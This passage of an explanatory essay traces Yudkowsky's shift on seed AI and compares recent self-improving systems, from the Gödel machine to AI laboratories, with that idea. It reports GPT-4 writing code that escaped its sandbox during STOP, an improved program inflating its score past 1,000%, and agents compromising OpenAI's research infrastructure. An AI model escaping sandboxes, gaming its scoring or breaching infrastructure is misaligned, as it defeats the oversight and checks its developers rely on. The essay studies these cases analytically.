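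The final break apparently came when Yudkowsky began to think of an AI as an optimization process, something that steers the world toward particular outcomes. Such a process can be extremely effective whether or not the outcomes are good. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes this change in his thinking, according to a summary in a later rerun of the post. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's guide to the posts on LessWrong, dates the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003 and its last step to 2003.

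In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky compared his former plan to building a gun, loading it and pointing it at his own head. "I knew I had to stop," he wrote, and he resolved to say that he was not ready and did not yet know how to build an AI. This was a personal decision, so it does not show when the Institute gave up the idea of coding a seed AI. The Institute had warned against early applications in January 2002, but because they would be a distraction, not because they were dangerous. A remark Yudkowsky made in December 2002, quoted by a reader in the essay's comments, suggests that he still felt pressed for time. He would have liked other organizations to work on enhancing human intelligence, at a cost of at least $100 million a year, but nobody was paying for it, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

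Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the same comments that the new strategy was risky. He thought that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving the harder problem first was unlikely to win the race. The group might also miss important things by working without a concrete design. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, and preferred one that would probably kill us to one that almost certainly would. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was a restriction on which AIs one could build at all, not a separate module to add to one. Other researchers kept telling him that if he delayed, someone else would get there first. He thought that nobody could see what the problem required without putting rivals and time pressure out of mind.

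Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had himself made much the same argument as Legg's, against Brown. A hypothetical example shows why he could reject it in 2008. Suppose a hurried team has a 50% chance of building the first superintelligence, and a careful team has a 40% chance. If every superintelligence does what is right, the team should hurry. But if a hurried design is safe half the time and a careful one is safe nine times out of ten, hurrying gives a 25% chance of a safe result and care gives 36%. Legg's objection still matters, because there is a 60% chance that the careful team loses to a rival who may not be careful. If the careful team's chance of being first were only 10%, its chance of producing a safe result would be 9%.

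### The same runaway, with different goals

Yudkowsky continued to expect runaway self-improvement throughout. *Creating Friendly AI* warns that AIs might improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly by human standards. In late 2008, a few months after the posts about his errors, he defended his prediction of a rapid takeoff against Hanson. The page with the Gandhi example calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", but it still describes a feedback cycle that "would shoot upward and arrive at superintelligence". He had stopped trying to build a seed AI right away, but the page gives his research program as a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself, including the part that does the modifying.

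Yudkowsky's change of mind was so drastic because he expected a fast takeoff both before and after it. As long as he believed intelligence led to good goals, a fast takeoff was desirable, because the AI would quickly pass the stage at which it could make stupid mistakes. Once he thought an AI would keep whatever goals it had, a fast takeoff meant people might have no time to correct an error before the AI was too powerful to stop. Someone who expected slow progress could have changed his mind about goals without becoming nearly so alarmed.

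Eliezer Yudkowsky originally thought that volunteers all over the world should build a seed AI, then that a private team should, and later that the team should first solve the problem of Friendliness. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should agree to stop its development.

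## Do the self-improving systems built since work as a seed AI was meant to?

Since 2000, researchers have designed programs that rewrite some of their own code, and AI companies have begun using their models to help develop the next ones. Yudkowsky's 1998 plan suggests four tests for comparing them with a seed AI:

- Does the system change the part of itself that makes the improvements?
- Does it understand what it changes, in Yudkowsky's sense of being able to tell what a part is for and whether it is useful?
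- Do its gains make later gains easier to find?
- Can it continue without people?

Eurisko could improve its heuristics but not its control loop, and it depended on Lenat's regular help.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest design is theoretical. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself.

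The machine begins with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. They also define its utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then works like this:

1. The proof searcher produces a candidate rewrite and tries to prove a theorem about it.
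2. The theorem has to state that making this rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search.
3. If the searcher finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.
4. If not, the search continues.

Because the machine must compare each rewrite with further searching, it doesn't simply accept the first small gain it finds. Suppose 100 days remain and the present code earns 1 point a day. A rewrite that earns 2 points a day but deletes the proof searcher would earn 200 points. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite that earns 3 points a day after ten days, waiting would earn 10 + 270 = 280 points. The theorem that switching now is better than searching further is then false, so a machine with sound axioms can't prove it.

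In theory, the Gödel machine does very well on all four tests. It can rewrite its own searcher. It has a formal version of the full explanation Yudkowsky wanted to give Elisson, covering its code, hardware and goal. A faster searcher would find later improvements sooner. People have nothing left to do once they write the axioms.

The search is too slow to be practical. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10^20 of the time. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem. But 10^20 steps would take about 3,000 years on a computer that runs a billion steps a second.

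Many useful changes also have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some improvements. More often, the value of a change depends on facts nobody can write down as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI programming assistant that gets an extra tool for running tests. The tool might help the assistant or confuse it, depending on the underlying model's training and the task.

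Schmidhuber answered that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproven improvements by trying them out, and later systems do the same.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that improves its own scaffolding, the ordinary code that calls a language model several times and combines the answers. The starting program, called the "improver", takes a piece of code, a function that scores the code, and a language model. It prompts the model for better versions, scores them and returns the best.

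Since the improver is code, it can work on itself. Its score is the average result it achieves when improving solutions to a set of test problems. The researchers gave the improver its own source code and had it try to raise that score. GPT-4, the language model in the main experiment, proposed new versions, and the old improver picked the one that scored highest. The new improver then took over and repeated the process.

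In the main test problem, a hidden rule labels ten-digit strings of ones and zeros according to whether they have an odd number of ones in certain positions. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. The original improver scored about 61% with GPT-4, and the average score over five runs rose during the first one to three rounds of self-improvement.

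One improved version also beat the original on five problems not used in developing it. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on finding values that satisfy a long logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations. These scores measure how well the improver solved other problems, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at those without getting better at improving itself.

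With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell instead. Only three of 25 runs (12%) produced a gain of at least 3%. The starting scaffolding was the same, so whether self-improvement worked depended on the language model. Because STOP could not change that model, its developers wrote that it was "not full recursive self-improvement".

STOP's proposals suggest that it understood more of what it changed than Eurisko did. GPT-4 proposed recognized search methods, such as keeping the several best attempts and developing each further. It could apply such ideas to the scaffolding because that was readable code, but it had no similar access to its own weights.

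The experiment also had the same scoring problem as Eurisko. One "improved" program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring function reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. People therefore still had to check that a higher score meant a better program. GPT-4 also wrote code that avoided the sandbox, which restricted what the program could do, in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts at improvement. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

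### AlphaEvolve

STOP worked on small puzzles, whereas AlphaEvolve has improved software that Google uses to train its models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind white paper. A person writes a function that scores solutions, supplies a starting program, which may be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. AlphaEvolve then prompts Google's Gemini language models with an earlier program from its database, along with other successful attempts and their scores, and the models propose edits to that program. The system runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first, and stores promising versions for later rounds.

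AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the work of a kernel, a small program for a basic operation, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that keeps 0.7% of Google's computing power from sitting idle. These are the company's own measurements. The white paper says the kernel work took days instead of several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks of engineering.

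Gemini, working inside AlphaEvolve, helped speed up the training of Gemini. This loop is real but very weak. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that it accounted for roughly 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about another 4%. The saving makes the model more intelligent only if Google spends it on more training. Even then, the gain would be less than a tenth of a point on Epoch's index, based on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points.

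AlphaEvolve also changes a little of its own method. Its language models generate instructions for their future prompts, and the system develops these alongside the solutions. When Novikov and colleagues turned this feature off, results on one of their test tasks got worse. The rest of the search procedure and the models' weights stay fixed. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with more capable language models, so a better Gemini should improve AlphaEvolve, but people have to train and install it.

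People also have to decide what counts as better. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but specifying a search correctly can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts put significant effort over many months into discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions.

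### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea, because the program that does the work is also the program under revision. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Its language model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round had these steps:

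1. The system chooses a parent from its archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance on a set of programming problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on a few problems, and on more if it does well.
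5. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from open-source software, up from 20%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace exact pieces of text rather than whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

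Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with these tests, which created a different risk, that the system would discard a change that looks bad now but may be necessary for a much better one later. They kept weaker agents in the archive for this reason, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When they removed the archive and made the system always build on its latest version, one bad modification could hold back everything that followed.

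They also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, however good its descendants had become. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. This is direct evidence that some gains made later gains easier, and Yudkowsky had no such evidence in 1998. But it doesn't show that the gains were growing. A rise of 30 points over 80 rounds averages less than 0.4 points a round, and a single run took about two weeks.

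The system left two important things unchanged, the language model and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues wrote that agents could in principle rewrite their own training programs too, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computing power. They also assumed that an agent that solves more programming problems is better at modifying itself. This is more plausible for programming than for most tasks, since self-modification is programming, but STOP's developers had warned about the same assumption.

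Other systems loosen some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of the productivity of a "clade", meaning an agent and its descendants. This addresses the worry that a good programmer may produce weak descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, changes its own tools while working on a problem.

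Scaffolding improvements that an agent develops for one model can also help a newer one. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems in Zhang and colleagues' original agent and 59.5% in the improved one. But scaffolding can't replace a better model indefinitely. Models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to close to the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not train any of them.

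### AI laboratories as self-improving systems

AI companies increasingly use existing models to help train new ones. If the system is taken to be a whole laboratory, including its staff, computers and models, then the system does change the part of itself that makes the improvements.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company could attribute to Claude. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. All of these figures are the company's own. The share of code that a program writes is also a poor measure of its share of the work, since a compiler produces all the machine instructions in a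 finished program without designing it.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for tasks where people have already defined success. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

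In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how far they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

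Anthropic also tested research judgment directly by asking Claude for a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unproductive direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had already made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

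In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. Yet Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report from the same month on the model's abilities and risks.

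These findings are compatible. Suppose that writing code takes 40 of every 100 days of work on a new model, and AI makes coding five times as fast. The whole project then takes 68 days, so the laboratory works only about 1.5 times as fast. The remaining tasks limit the overall speed, and Anthropic says its engineers' review of code has already become a bottleneck.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. In September the company said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents,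 not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

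There is less evidence from outside the companies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases can't establish a general rate of success, but they fit the companies' own reports that agents are much better at carrying out research than at judging it.

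### Models are not source code

| System | Changes what makes the improvements? | Understands what it changes? | Do gains help later gains? | Continues without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Yes, including its proof searcher | Yes, by formal proof | In theory | In theory, after people write the axioms |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Scaffolding only | Partly | For a few rounds, with a strong model | During a run, with a score that people define |
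| AlphaEvolve | Its prompts, and some code for training its models | Partly | Slightly | No, people set each problem and install new models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, but not its model or the selection process | Partly | Yes, over 80 rounds | During a run, on tests that people choose |
| AI laboratories | Yes, by training new models | The training code, but little of the resulting model | Probably, by an uncertain amount | No |

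The systems in the table that work get most of their ability from a language model, and none of them can edit that model the way Yudkowsky expected Elisson to edit itself. A seed AI that planned badly was supposed to find the code responsible and write a better version. A language model's planning ability lies in its weights, which contain no planning code to rewrite. To improve that ability, someone has to change the training data or method, train the model again and test whether it plans better.

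Training is expensive, so researchers try most ideas on small models first, but the results don't always carry over to larger ones. For example, the method that Claude's agents discovered for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic deploys. An AI can now easily write and test a change to its scaffolding, but changing the model itself takes a large share of a company's computers, and the company decides whether to provide them.

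That decision gives people some control over the process. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it further restricted one class of models, and the computing power assigned to that class fell by 59%. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions did not slow the laboratory as a whole very much.

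### The same loop with a longer cycle?

The opposing view is that none of this changes the basic process. If each model helps build a better one, and the better one helps more, the series is improving recursively, even if no model ever edits its own weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that the process might before long reach the point where every Claude designs and trains its own successor without help from people.

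This view has much in its favor. Good's ultraintelligent machine was also meant to design other machines rather than edit itself. The definition in *From Grind to Grasp* likewise requires only that each system make the next improvement easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a program can make useful changes without being able to predict their effects, as long as it can test them.

Anthropic adds that AI advances mostly by making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely through great insights. It says Claude already does this kind of work well. This is close to Hanson's old claim that improvement consists of many small insights. Hanson used it to argue that no single program would race ahead by itself, while Anthropic uses it to argue that AI could soon do most of the work of improving AI. Both can be right if several laboratories automate their research at about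 the same time.

But Yudkowsky's forecast depends on the length of the cycle. If a new generation of models takes four months, ten generations take more than three years. An hour-long takeoff would be impossible unless the cycle became vastly shorter or most of the improvement came from changes that don't require a new model, such as scaffolding. AI might shorten the cycle by making training more efficient, but a laboratory may instead use the savings to train a larger model, and the next generation would then take just as long.

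People are also still involved in improving these systems. For now, an AI laboratory resembles Engelbart's team, which used its own tools to build better ones, more than it resembles Elisson. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it would work under human supervision.

Even if people were no longer involved, building a successor would differ from self-editing in how well an AI could preserve its goals, a problem that worried Yudkowsky after 2001. His argument that an AI would preserve its goals assumed that it could predict how a change would affect them. A model that trains a successor can't simply copy its goals into the new weights, or check for them by reading those weights. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehavior of present models could become more frequent and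 harder to understand as models build their successors.
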